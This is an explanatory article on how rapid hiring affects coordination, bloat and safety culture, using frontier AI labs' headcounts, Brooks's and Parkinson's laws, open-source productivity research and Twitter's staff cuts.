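# Fast-Growing Organisations: Bloat, Loss of Direction and Whether Rapid Hiring Can Keep a Safety Culture

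## Growth, size and the case for concern

Organisational growth is an increase in the number of people who work for a company, public agency, charity or other employer. Most organisations grow slowly, but some technology companies double or triple their staff within a year, usually because investors have given them a lot of money and they fear that a rival will beat them. People who have lived through such rapid growth tend to complain afterwards that meetings multiplied, nobody could say what certain jobs were for, the founders lost track of the work, and the new people never learned how the place used to run.

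These are ordinary business troubles when a mistake means a missed deadline. They matter more in an organisation that handles something dangerous, and some frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, describe themselves that way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that the company wanted every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity. Anthropic's staff had more than doubled in the ten months to the end of September. It is unclear whether a company can hire at that rate and keep a safety culture, meaning the shared attitudes and habits that give safety problems the attention they deserve.

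### Size and speed

Complaints about growth usually mix up size and speed, which cause different problems. Size is the number of people in an organisation. Speed is how quickly that number is rising, and therefore how many of those people are new. A simple measure of speed is the growth factor, which is headcount at the end of a year divided by headcount at its start. A company that goes from 100 people to 250 in a year has a growth factor of 2.5.

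A hospital with 5,000 staff and a growth factor of 1 has departments, committees, forms, and several managers between a ward nurse and the chief executive. Hiring more slowly would not reduce its paperwork. If few people leave, though, nearly everybody there knows how things work and whom to call when something breaks. A start-up that has grown from 20 people to 60 since January has almost none of this structure, so removing layers of management would not help it. But two thirds of its people arrived this year, and they may not know why the founders insist on a second signature before anything ships.

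The growth factor does not reflect hiring to replace leavers. If a fifth of the hospital's nurses leave every year and the hospital replaces them all, its growth factor stays at 1, although a fifth of its nurses are new at any given time.

An organisation may also change direction deliberately. If a charity doubles in size and drops its original cause, growth may have made it lose direction, or its trustees may have decided to drop the cause and then hired people to do something else. The two cases look much alike from outside, so it is easy to blame growth for the trustees' decision.

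### From one room to layers of managers

Four people who share a room need no system for keeping each other informed. They overhear things, they argue until they agree, and when one of them changes the plan the others know by lunchtime. With seven or eight, a meeting of the whole group still works, though not very well, and some people stop talking in it. Somewhere around ten or twelve the group has to split, because no single meeting lets everyone take part. (These are rules of thumb from people who have run small teams, not measurements, and a patient group will stretch them.)

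After the split into teams, somebody has to carry information between them. At first the founder does it. When there are too many teams for one person to follow, the founder appoints managers, and later managers of managers. How soon this happens depends on the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager.

If every manager has ten direct reports, an organisation can reach 11 people with no layer of managers between the chief executive and the staff. One layer allows 111 people, two layers 1,111 and three layers 11,111. With five direct reports per manager, the organisation needs its first layer once it passes 6 people, and a company of 5,300 needs five layers instead of three.

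Wide spans keep the chief executive closer to the work but leave each manager less time for each person. Narrow spans do the reverse. A more distant chief executive also finds it harder to spot a bad manager, since the manager will not report the problem and the staff may not dare to. A chief executive with two managers can address this by regularly meeting the people who report to them. With six managers who each have six reports, there are 36 more people to see, and the meetings tend to lapse.

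No real company is this regular, but the calculation shows that layers accumulate slowly. At a constant span of ten, an organisation has to grow roughly tenfold before it needs another layer.

### How fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. The published headcounts for the two companies come from several sources and do not fully match.

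The best source for 2023 is The Information, a technology news outlet that counted staff at several AI companies late that year. Other companies were hiring alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere, which develops language models, went from 150 people to 275 over the same months, and Synthesia, which makes AI video software, went from 139 to 300. The sources for the middle of the period are a magazine profile, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025), and Contrary Research, an investor-run research site that relayed remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

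The recent OpenAI figures come from two unnamed people cited by the Financial Times, whose report Tetley (2026) relayed in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*. Anthropic's latest headcount is better supported. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gave it alongside share data from the company's registration forms, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) used the same number in a calculation based on the final prospectus.

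| Date | Company | Headcount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | Anthropic | 85 | The Information |
| February 2023 | OpenAI | 375 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI | 770 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | Anthropic | 300 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | Anthropic | fewer than 200 | Kahn |
| By November 2024 | Anthropic | about 950 | Amodei, via Contrary Research |
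| 2025, no month given | Anthropic | 1,097 | Contrary Research |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | about 2,300 | Kahn |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | about 4,500 | Financial Times, via Tetley |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic | about 5,300 | Cameron; EconoTimes |
| End of 2026 (plan) | OpenAI | about 8,000 | Financial Times, via Tetley |

The two late-2023 figures for Anthropic cannot both be right unless they refer to different months or count different people. The higher one is more likely, since Amodei also used about 300 as the starting point for the next year's growth. Two earlier figures also conflict. Contrary Research described the 1,097 employees of 2025 as a 471% increase since 2022. That implies a staff of about 192 in 2022, more than twice the 85 that The Information reported for the start of 2023.

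These disagreements make a large difference to the estimated growth rate for 2023. Anthropic's staff grew by a factor of 3.5 that year if it went from 85 people to 300, but only about 1.6 if it started with 192. The disagreements matter less over the whole period from the start of 2023 to September 2026, when staff multiplied by about three every year if the company began with 85 people and by about 2.4 if it began with 192.

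Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring to protect quality: "Talent density beats talent mass." If so, the slowdown was short. The company had about 2,300 people a year later and 5,300 ten months after that. Over those ten months it grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a net gain of some 70 people a week, compared with about four a week in 2023. It was probably larger still by its flotation in November 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, gave 5,300 as the number of employees who gained from the flotation, but that looks like the September count reused.

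OpenAI's growth looks smoother, though that may be only because its counts are more than two years apart. It went from 770 people in late 2023 to 4,500 in March 2026, a little more than doubling every year. Its plan to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 would continue almost exactly the same pace, although it attracted attention as a hiring spree. The 8,000 figure is only a planned headcount.

### The case against growing fast

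The worry is that a growing group loses its shared understanding of the work, its ability to change course, and the time it needs to absorb newcomers.

A leader who knows what everyone is doing makes better decisions and notices problems that fall between two people's jobs, which nobody else is in a position to fix. Staff who know how the leader thinks can settle most questions without asking. Both kinds of understanding depend on a lot of unplanned conversation, and a leader who spends the week managing managers has little time for it. Colleagues also need to understand one another directly, because a manager who had to relay every useful message between two teams would have no time for anything else. As the group grows, more people work from an outdated plan, and some of their work has to be thrown away.

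Changing course also gets harder because people are hired to do particular things. A company of six that writes prescription software for pharmacies might discover after a year that pharmacists really need help with their stock. The six can argue about it for a week and start again. At sixty people, the company has salespeople who have promised the prescription product to customers, engineers who know only prescriptions, and a chief executive too busy to consider whether the product is the right one, so it is easier to carry on. A new venture's first idea is quite likely to be wrong, so the company has made itself rigid just when it most needed to change.

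A hopeless recruit does damage, but sooner or later somebody acts. A mediocre recruit causes problems for longer, because they stay, make friends who will defend them, and before long are interviewing candidates. Even good recruits need time to learn the habits of an unusually careful group, and if the next intake arrives before the last one has finished learning, new people end up being trained by colleagues who are only half-trained themselves. Careful selection could reduce this problem. Amodei wrote, in a post that Fore quoted, that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice it was known for. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's appeal, and people who want to work somewhere careful don't necessarily know how to be careful, but they presumably need less persuading to learn.

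Growing organisations lose shared understanding and the ability to change direction mainly because of their size, while their difficulty absorbing newcomers depends mainly on how fast they grow. The difference is important for the frontier labs because the most vivid part of the argument is the loss of the single room where everyone can talk, and they outgrew that room years ago. If each manager has ten direct reports, Anthropic could double again from 5,300 people without adding a layer of management. But at least 3,000 of those 5,300 people had been there for less than ten months, and a large organisation doesn't absorb that proportion of newcomers any more easily than a small one.

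The argument applies only to hard, uncertain work, where the plan may be wrong and people have to use judgement. A laundry chain opening its fortieth branch knows what a branch needs and can hire as fast as it can find staff. A frontier lab does both kinds of work. According to Kahn, Anthropic in late 2025 was hiring many salespeople, support engineers and marketers as well as researchers. A new account manager in Tokyo does not strain the company's judgement about dangerous models in the way a new research lead might. On this argument, organisations can still grow, but a group doing uncertain work should grow more slowly than most such groups do, and should first try easier remedies: clearing bottlenecks, improving communication and teaching existing staff to do more. Reasoning alone cannot settle how large any of these losses is in practice.

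Apart from the status that a big team brings its manager, the labs hire because rivals are hiring and customers are waiting. Tetley described OpenAI's plan as a way to fend off Anthropic and Google in a race for corporate buyers, and according to Fried, nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year. The labs also need people for safety and security work, such as the red-teamers who attack Anthropic's models to find their weaknesses. Another example is the staff of Promptfoo, a start-up with tools for testing AI agents before release, which OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy.

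The need for safety staff complicates the case for slow growth. Kahn reported that Anthropic's threat-intelligence group, which investigates users whose requests look suspicious, had caught Chinese hackers using Claude to get into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam. If Anthropic had stayed at 300 people to protect its habits, it might not have had anyone available to investigate such users.

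## Coordination cost

Coordination cost is the time and effort people spend keeping their work consistent with everyone else's rather than doing the work itself. If an engineer spends a morning finding out whether another team has already changed the login page, the cost includes that morning and the time of the colleague who stops work to answer.

Coordination takes up staff time through communication and training. Communication continues for as long as people work together and tends to take more of everyone's week as the organisation gets bigger. Training takes time from experienced staff, who answer newcomers' questions, check their work and fix what they break. This ends once a newcomer can work alone, so the time lost to training depends on how fast the organisation hires rather than how big it is.

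Suppose every recruit takes up one month of an experienced colleague's time. A company that grows from 100 people to 110 in a year then spends ten months of work on training, out of the 1,200 that its original staff have to give, and will hardly notice. If it grows to 300, training takes 200 of the 1,200, or a sixth of what the original staff could have done. At the same month per recruit, Anthropic's growth from about 2,300 people to 5,300 in ten months would have cost about an eighth of its existing staff's time. (One month is a guess, and for research work it may be low.)

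### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers. When the project fell behind schedule, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In his 1975 essay collection *The Mythical Man-Month*, he generalised this into the rule software engineers now call Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later.

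Managers often estimate a job in person-months and assume that ten people working for a year will get as much done as twenty working for six months. Brooks pointed out that this is true of the wage bill but not of progress. People and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide the task and do their parts without talking to one another, as apple pickers can. Some jobs consist of steps that must be done in order, so extra people have to wait. Others can be divided, but the parts have to fit together, so everyone who joins spends some of the week talking to the people working on connected parts. A large software program usually involves both difficulties.

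Suppose four engineers have 12 person-months of work left and a deadline in two months. They would need three months on their own, so their manager hires two more people, calculating that six can finish in two. In the first month, two of the original engineers train the newcomers while the other two keep working, which leaves 10 person-months of work. Dividing the job among six people instead of four also means redoing some finished work and testing more connections between the pieces, which adds, say, another two person-months. The six now have 12 person-months of work left, which takes them two more months. They finish after three months in total, no sooner than the original four would have, and any further problem makes them later.

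If n people have R person-months of work left, they will finish in R/n months. If k newcomers join and add C person-months of one-off work (their own learning time, their teachers' time and the rework), the larger group will finish in (R + C)/(n + k) months. That is sooner only if C/k is less than R/n, meaning that each newcomer adds, on average, fewer person-months of work than the number of months the existing team still needs. In the example both figures are three.

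This explains why the law is about late projects. With two years of work left, a newcomer who takes up three person-months of effort is worth adding, at least before counting the extra communication, which the condition leaves out and which never ends. With six weeks left, the same person takes up more effort than they can contribute. In Brooks's own example, which Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law* quotes, he judged that adding six people to a team of three would produce a worse result, and later, than keeping the three and moving the deadline. He also called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". The law doesn't cover a company that doubles its staff for a product due in three years.

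### Counting pairs

Communication load is usually measured by counting the pairs of people who might need to talk. Each of n people can pair with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Wikipedia's article on *The Mythical Man-Month* gives the example of 50 developers, who form 1,225 pairs. A company of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs and a company of 3,000 has 4,498,500, so tripling the staff multiplies the number of pairs by about nine.

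Taken literally, the formula overstates how much people in a company need to talk to each other. If every pair needed just one minute of conversation a week, each person would spend almost 17 hours a week talking in the smaller company and 50 hours in the larger one, which would leave no time for other work. Plenty of companies with 3,000 people get things done, so most of those pairs can't be talking.

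Companies reduce the need for everyone to coordinate directly by putting people in teams and agreeing on fixed interfaces between them, which are rules about what one team's work provides to another's. For example, a payments team might promise to accept refund requests in a certain format. Anyone can then send requests in that format without knowing who is on the payments team or how its software works.

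A company of 1,000 people could be split into 125 teams of eight, each dealing with the rest of the company through one representative. Each team contains 28 pairs, or 3,500 in all, and the representatives form another 7,750 pairs among themselves. The total is 11,250, about 2% of what the formula gives. With 3,000 people, there are 375 teams, 10,500 pairs inside them and 70,125 pairs of representatives.

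That is still a sevenfold rise, and nine tenths of it comes from pairs of representatives. An ordinary team member talks to seven people at either size, while a representative goes from 131 contacts to 381, which is far too many to keep up with. So companies put the representatives into groups as well, each with its own representative, and so on upwards. If all these groups have eight members, there are about four pairs per person, however large the company gets.

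| Who talks to whom | Pairs among 1,000 people | Pairs among 3,000 people | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone | 499,500 | 4,498,500 | 9 times |
| Teams of eight, every representative to every other | 11,250 | 80,625 | 7.2 times |
| Teams of eight, representatives also in groups of eight at each level | about 4,000 | about 12,000 | 3 times |

In the last arrangement, a question from one end of the company to the other has to pass through several people, any of whom may delay it or get it slightly wrong. Teams that never meet may also build the same thing twice, as has happened at OpenAI. Interfaces save conversation, but people have to start talking again when the payments team changes its format or a refund comes up that the format doesn't allow for. Real organisations lie somewhere between the top and bottom rows, depending on how cleanly their work divides, and arithmetic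 can't determine where.

### Measurements from open-source software

Open-source software is convenient for studying coordination cost. Anyone can offer changes to an open-source project, and GitHub, a website that hosts many such projects, keeps a public record of every commit (a bundle of changes) and who made it. Researchers can therefore compare a project's output when few people worked on it with its output when many did.

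Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, compared output per team member with team size in 58 of the 100 most frequently copied projects on GitHub, each with at least 50 developers. (Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer, found that people pull less hard in larger groups.) The data covered about 580,000 commits by 30,000 people. They measured each week's output as the number of characters developers added, deleted or replaced, and defined the team as everyone who had committed anything in the previous 295 days. Output per member fell steeply as teams grew. On their fitted curve, doubling the team cuts each member's output by about 45%, so total output rises by only about 10%. When they divided the output only among people who had committed something that week, the drop per member was about 22%.

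Two years earlier, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, had found the opposite. They compared the number of commits in each five-day period with the number of people active in that period, across 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. On average, output rose as the number of people to the power 4/3, so doubling the group multiplies its output by 2.5, and each person produces about a quarter more. They suggested this was partly because commits prompt other commits, as when somebody fixes a bug in a colleague's new code. They also noted that a few people do most of the work in open source. A larger group is more likely to include one of them, so its output per person could be higher even if working together helped nobody.

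Scholtes and his co-authors objected to measuring output by commits, since people in big teams tend to split their work into smaller commits. The choice of measure probably explains little of the disagreement, though. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) compared eight measures of output, including commits, characters and lines of code, and found that they largely rose and fell together.

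Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, attributed the conflicting results to differences in the samples. Of their 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, and Scholtes and colleagues had left out projects of that size. Maillart and Sornette proposed that output per person stays steady or rises until 30 to 50 people are working at the same time, and that the decline Scholtes and colleagues found may apply to larger projects.

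This is at best part of the answer. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, ran each method on the other group's projects. Sornette's method showed output growing faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 large projects. Scholtes's method showed output per person falling in 130 of the 159 projects they could trace from Sornette's sample, most of them small. The result therefore depended more on the method than on the choice of projects.

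Gut and Goldman also found a bias in each group's analysis. Sornette's group had kept only the 250-day periods in which the link between people and output was statistically significant, which tends to exclude periods when extra people made little difference. Scholtes's group had included each project's earliest days, when a founder or two may upload code they wrote before the project went public, which makes tiny teams look far more productive than they were. Correcting for both biases reduced the disagreement but didn't eliminate it. Sornette's method still showed output growing faster than team size in 176 of 206 projects, while Scholtes's showed this in only 76 of 207.

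Some of what remains probably comes from how team members are counted. With a 295-day window, somebody who fixed one typo in March still counts as a member in November and lowers the average. Counting only the people active in the same five days has the opposite fault, because more people turn up in the rush before a release and each of them does more. The larger group then appears to have caused output that really came from the deadline.

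The best estimate so far is from Gote and colleagues. They picked 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, spread across that range so that GitHub's thousands of tiny projects would not dominate the sample. They also removed the very largest commits, which often come from uploads of existing code. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, those twice as large produced 22% to 30% less per person, so their total output was 40% to 56% higher. At the same rate, a team that tripled would produce between 1.7 and 2 times as much. That is a serious loss per person, but far smaller than the roughly ninefold rise in pairs of team members might suggest. Without the adjustment for collaboration patterns, the drop per person was only 13% to 21%, and team size accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation in output per person. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues,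 2025) repeated the analysis on ten projects with four different data-extraction tools and found lower output per person in larger teams with all four.

The average can fall even if the core developers work exactly as before, because popular projects attract casual contributors who do very little. Scholtes and his co-authors got similar results after removing everyone who had committed only once, but they did not track what happened to the core group as others joined. This effect should be smaller in a company that hires full-time staff, but such a company also spends time on coordination, such as meetings, that GitHub does not record.

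The evidence for software firms is thinner and more mixed. Maxwell and colleagues found in 1996 that productivity fell with team size in European space, military and industrial projects, and attributed this to communication problems. The main later study, by Lavazza and colleagues and described by Gut and Goldman, used an industry database that measures output in function points, which reflect what a program does for its user rather than how much code it contains. Lavazza and colleagues discarded more than half the records as unreliable and mostly could not detect any effect of scale. Productivity rose with scale in Java and Visual Basic projects but fell in projects written in PL/I, an older programming language. Gut and Goldman also cite two reviews of the wider literature. One started from 121 publications and judged the effect of team size to be slightly negative, and the other started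 from 99 and judged it to be moderately negative.

Larger software teams usually produce somewhat less per person, though the size of the drop is uncertain and may be close to zero in some firms. It is unclear how far this applies to a frontier lab. Gote and colleagues were unsure whether their findings would hold even for ordinary commercial software, and Gut and Goldman regard commits by AI agents as an unsolved problem for this kind of measurement.

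### Which work suffers most

The loss of output per person as teams grow varies far more between projects than the averages suggest. Scholtes and colleagues compared the two extremes among the largest projects in their sample. Doubling the team was associated with a drop in output per person of about 8% in Specs and about 73% in ZF2, enough to nearly halve ZF2's total output. Some of the difference may be due to age, since a finished product needs fewer new lines of code, but the two projects also organise their work very differently.

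Scholtes and his co-authors mapped who had edited whose lines in two software projects. The network was sparse for Specs, a catalogue of more than 7,000 software libraries, where a few people look after each entry and have no reason to edit anyone else's. It was dense for ZF2, a website-building framework whose parts depend on one another. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, 2019) found that developers produce less when they edit a colleague's code than when they edit their own, presumably because they first have to understand it or ask about it.

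Extra people therefore help least with work that cannot be divided, such as deciding what a product is for or giving a complicated system one coherent design. For such work, Brooks advised letting a few specialists make most of the changes and hiring others to support them. A study by Murić and colleagues, summarised by Gut and Goldman, provides some evidence for this. Among GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, output per person was higher where a few developers did most of the work.

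Safety work is harder still when the danger lies in how the parts interact. Suppose one team at an AI company gives a model a new tool that can reach the internet, while another team runs safety tests that assume the model has no internet access. Both teams have respected their interfaces and passed their own checks, but the tests are no longer valid. Only someone who knows about both the tool and the assumption will notice. In a group of eight, nearly everyone will know about both, but in a company of 125 teams perhaps nobody will, because the teams were set up so that people wouldn't have to follow each other's work.

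The pairs formula is more useful for counting possible clashes than it was for counting conversations. Those 125 teams form 7,750 pairs whose work might clash, and although most pairs have unrelated work, somebody has to work out which ones don't. An interface saves two teams a conversation but doesn't make their work less likely to clash. A growing company can therefore keep its coordination cost low and its output per person high by skipping the conversations that would have caught clashes, and none of the measures in the open-source studies would reveal the problem.

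## Bloat

Bloat is the staff, layers of management and procedures that an organisation could remove without harming its purpose, including its safety. One can test a post for bloat by asking what would get worse, and how soon, if it disappeared. If nothing would ever get worse, the post is bloat, even if the person in it works hard.

Time spent on coordination often looks like bloat but may be worthwhile. A weekly meeting between two engineering teams produces no software, but it is useful if the teams would otherwise break each other's code. It becomes bloat if it continues after their work no longer overlaps.

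Slack is easily mistaken for bloat. It means spare people, time or equipment that look idle but that the organisation needs when something goes wrong, such as the anaesthetist a hospital keeps on call overnight. On most nights the hospital could send the anaesthetist home without harm. A manager who judges posts by an ordinary week will therefore cut slack along with bloat, and won't notice the mistake until there is an emergency.

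### Parkinson's law

The best-known explanation of bloat began as satire. In *Parkinson's Law*, an essay for The Economist, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) argued that the number of officials in a department is unrelated to the amount of work it has. According to The Irish Times' *Why work will always expand to fill the available time*, he got the idea in 1944, as a major in a joint army and navy headquarters where his superiors sent down large amounts of paperwork.

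In the essay, an official called A feels overworked. A could resign, but would lose a pension. A could share the work with an equal, B, but B would then compete with A for the next promotion. A instead asks for two subordinates, C and D, because a single assistant who took half the work would be nearly A's equal. When C complains of overwork, A gives C two assistants and has to give D two as well, so seven people now do what A used to do alone.

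In Parkinson's account, everyone in the office is busy because they make work for each other. A letter reaches E, who decides that it is F's business. F drafts a reply, C rewrites the draft and consults D, and so on through the office. A then strikes out most of the changes, sends the reply A would have written anyway, and goes home late. If Parkinson was right, an organisation can't detect bloat by asking people whether they are busy.

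His main evidence came from the Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928 the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569, an increase of 78%. Over the same period the number of capital ships (the largest warships) in commission fell from 62 to 20, and the number of officers and men from 146,000 to 100,000. Aircraft and submarines had made the navy more complicated to run, but Parkinson pointed out that dockyard officials and clerks, who dealt with the new equipment, had increased by only 40%. The Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, by which time the empire was shrinking. He concluded, with mock precision, that any department will grow by between 5.17% and 6.56% a year whatever happens to its work. (He divided the total rise by the number of years. With compounding, the Admiralty's rate was about 4.2%.)

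Parkinson's figures are weak evidence for his explanation. More than half of the Colonial Office's growth came between 1939 and 1947, years that he left out of his growth rate because of the war. The Admiralty may have hired staff for the First World War and kept them afterwards, which would also be bloat but could happen without officials seeking more subordinates. The number of ships is also a poor measure of the Admiralty's workload, and negotiating a colony's independence may take more officials than governing it did. Parkinson didn't identify any post that either department could have done without.

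### The law as a model

Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, turned the story about A and the others into equations. Everyone in their model joins as a subordinate. Each year a share γ of the subordinates quits and a share p wins promotion, and every newly promoted official receives r new subordinates. A further share, q, reaches retirement age. If a department has N subordinates this year, next year it will have

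N × (1 − γ + (r − 1)p) × (1 − q).

The term (r − 1)p appears because each promotion removes one person from the subordinate ranks and adds r. The department grows exponentially if the number multiplying N is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The number of promoted staff eventually grows or shrinks at the same rate.

Suppose 1% of subordinates quit each year, 5% are promoted and each promotion brings two recruits, as in Parkinson's story. Without retirement, the department would grow by 4% a year. Retirement lowers this only slightly, because few people remain subordinates for a whole career. If careers last 40 years, the equations imply that about 0.2% of subordinates retire each year, so the department grows by 3.8% a year, close to the Admiralty's rate, and doubles roughly every 19 years. To keep its size constant, it would have to promote only about 2% of subordinates a year. If each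 promotion brought only one recruit, the department would shrink slowly at any promotion rate.

The model shows how little it takes to keep a department growing if nobody checks whether it needs the staff. It can't show whether Parkinson was right that the workload makes no difference, because its equations include neither a workload nor a budget.

It also shows that this kind of growth is slow. To double in a year with three recruits per promotion, a department would have to promote more than half of its subordinates. Promotions therefore can't explain growth as fast as Anthropic's, but a company growing that fast can still become bloated. Its leaders approve hundreds of posts a month and can't look closely at each one, and few staff have been there long enough to know which posts the work needs.

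### Headcount as status

Parkinson's officials want subordinates partly because subordinates make them more important. Some managers in technology firms admit to the same motive. *Every Achievement Has A Denominator*, an essay on engineering management, describes managers who measure their rank by the number of people under them, and says that "most of us secretly, sheepishly do it anyway". Promotion can also depend on team size. *Finding Managerial Scope*, a guide for engineering managers, gives the example of a 100-person company where a candidate might need to have managed five people to become a manager, 20 to become a director and 40 to become a vice-president. A manager with 18 reports then has a personal reason to hire two more, and little reason to point out that an AI agent could do the work instead. Managers of larger teams also tend to get larger budgets and higher pay.

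There is some evidence that managers let their own interests affect staffing. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (2022) examined managers who hold on to good staff to the detriment of the rest of the company, and found that managers with strong financial incentives to hoard were 31% more likely to do so. Managers of small teams were also 26% more likely to hoard, probably less because of status than because losing one person in four hurts a team more than losing one in forty. Keeping a good engineer from moving to another team is selfish, but it is different from creating an unnecessary post.

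Large firms may also have good reasons to keep hiring. A contributor to the online discussion *The large organizations we see are clearly not even remotely economically efficient* accepted that status matters but doubted that it was the main reason a firm like Apple keeps adding people. In a company of 10,000, a recruit who makes everyone else 0.01% more productive adds as much as one employee. The contributor also noted that a recruit can lower average performance without making anyone else perform worse. So the falling output per person in large open-source projects isn't proof of bloat, because a newcomer who contributes half the average still contributes something. But nobody can measure a gain of 0.01%, so a manager who wants a bigger team can always claim that a recruit will produce one.

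Chief executives sometimes conclude that they have hired too many people. Fortune (2023) recounted that in the summer of 2022 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's employees there were probably "a bunch of people at the company who shouldn't be here". Meta then cut about 21,000 jobs in two rounds, targeting middle managers in particular, and its share price rose sharply. The rise is weak evidence that the jobs were bloat, because a company that cuts useful work also saves money immediately, and the harm may take years to appear.

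### Do larger organisations have more managers?

Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024) found, in *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, that managers make up a smaller share of the staff in larger organisations. They fitted curves in which the number of managers rises as headcount to some power. A power of 1 would mean that managers grow in proportion to staff, and the power was below 1 for every type of organisation they examined. One might expect the opposite if administrators multiply as Parkinson described.

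| Organisations | Number in sample | Power | Managers after staff double | Change in managers' share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 121 | 0.94 | 1.92 times | −4% |
| Norwegian companies | 802 | 0.91 | 1.88 times | −6% |
| US universities (bachelor's level and above) | 1,344 | 0.85 | 1.80 times | −10% |
| South Korean companies | 2,759 | 0.72 | 1.65 times | −18% |

They explained this with a model in which any two people's work may clash. An organisation can tolerate the clashes, appoint managers to deal with them, or separate people into departments so that fewer arise. Without departments, the number of managers it needs rises with the square of the number of staff, much like the number of pairs in the argument about communication, but with departments it rises only in proportion to staff. Agencies and industries with a wider mix of occupations had more managers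 than expected for their size, so a research company that starts selling software to banks may need extra managers without being bloated.

Theorists have disagreed about how size affects an organisation's administrative share. The sociologist Peter Blau, using data on US employment agencies, proposed that organisations split into more specialised parts as they grow, though at a slowing rate, and that this splitting creates administrative work. *A model of classical organizational structure* contradicts Blau's theory on the overall effect of size. In that model, the administrative share rises with size and falls only during temporary stages of growth.

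The share of managers in a growing organisation depends largely on whether spans of control stay fixed. If every manager has ten direct reports, managers (counting the chief executive) make up 9.1% of an organisation of 11 people, 9.9% of one of 111 and 10.0% of one of 1,111. The share rises slightly overall but dips when recruits fill gaps in existing teams. If managers in larger organisations have more reports each, as the findings of Yang and colleagues suggest, the share falls.

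None of this quite refutes Parkinson, because he was writing about the same department at different dates, while Yang and colleagues compared different organisations. They also noted that administrative costs have risen over time in universities and many other places. And they counted only managers, but an organisation with very few managers could still give its engineers a lot of paperwork.

Procedures can be bloat too. *Red tape, organizational performance and employee outcomes*, which pooled results from research on public administration, found that red tape does small to medium harm to performance and to employees, and that rules an organisation imposes on itself do more harm than rules from outside. Researchers usually define red tape as rules that burden people without achieving their purpose, so some harm is to be expected. The findings differ for bureaucracy in general. *Not With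 A Bang, But A Whimper* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) used 1,000 Texas school districts to test private-sector stereotypes about why public bodies fail, and its result for bureaucracy directly contradicted the stereotype.

### The cuts at Twitter

Drastic cuts are the nearest thing to an experiment on bloat. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. The following April he told the BBC (2023) that its staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to 1,500 since he bought it, a cut of about 80%. He defended the sackings by saying the company would otherwise go bankrupt.

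X was still running in 2026, although Fortune (2022) had reported that industry insiders and departing programmers agreed in November 2022 that it might soon crash. It did have outages. International Business Times' *X (Twitter) Down?* (2026) described one in July 2026 as the latest of several that year.

The company clearly didn't need most of those 6,500 people to keep the site up day to day. But some of its resilience came from earlier spending on spare capacity. A former Twitter technical lead said in ITPro's *Ex-Twitter tech lead says platform's infrastructure can sustain engineering layoffs* that the company ran two data centres at once, each able to carry all the core services if the other failed. An accountant reviewing spending in 2021 might well have considered the second data centre wasteful.

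The early failures were mostly in less central parts of the service. Axios' *Twitter tech glitches mount as staffers depart* (2022) listed slow help for people with hacked accounts, missing login codes and trouble downloading personal data. In February 2023 an engineer accidentally deleted files for the system that limits how many tweets people can send. Fortune (2023), citing Platformer, reported that the team that would have fixed the problem had left in November, so for about three months that team had seemed unnecessary. By May, Musk regretted some of the cuts and was willing to rehire some of the people he had lost, according to another Fortune report (2023).

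A social network also has to attract users and, if it is funded by advertising, advertisers. Twitter's revenue reportedly fell by 35% in the last quarter of 2022 (Prakash, 2023), and Axios found advertisers worried that there were too few safety staff to watch for hate speech and misinformation. In September 2026, *X continues to lose EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported another decline in the platform's European audience. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the staff cuts, because Musk was a controversial owner who changed much else at the same time, and some advertisers left as soon as he arrived.

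The best evidence on safety staff comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which used its legal powers to make the company answer questions. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* records a 30% fall in trust and safety staff worldwide, much less than the cut across the whole company. But the company had lost 80% of its safety engineers and 52% of the moderators it employed directly. The median time to respond to a user's report had risen by 20% for tweets and by 75% for direct messages. These delays matter because the company relied entirely on user reports to find hateful direct messages, and they suggest that at least some of the lost staff had been doing useful work. The staff losses may not be the only cause, however, because the company had also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, and their owners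 may have generated extra reports.

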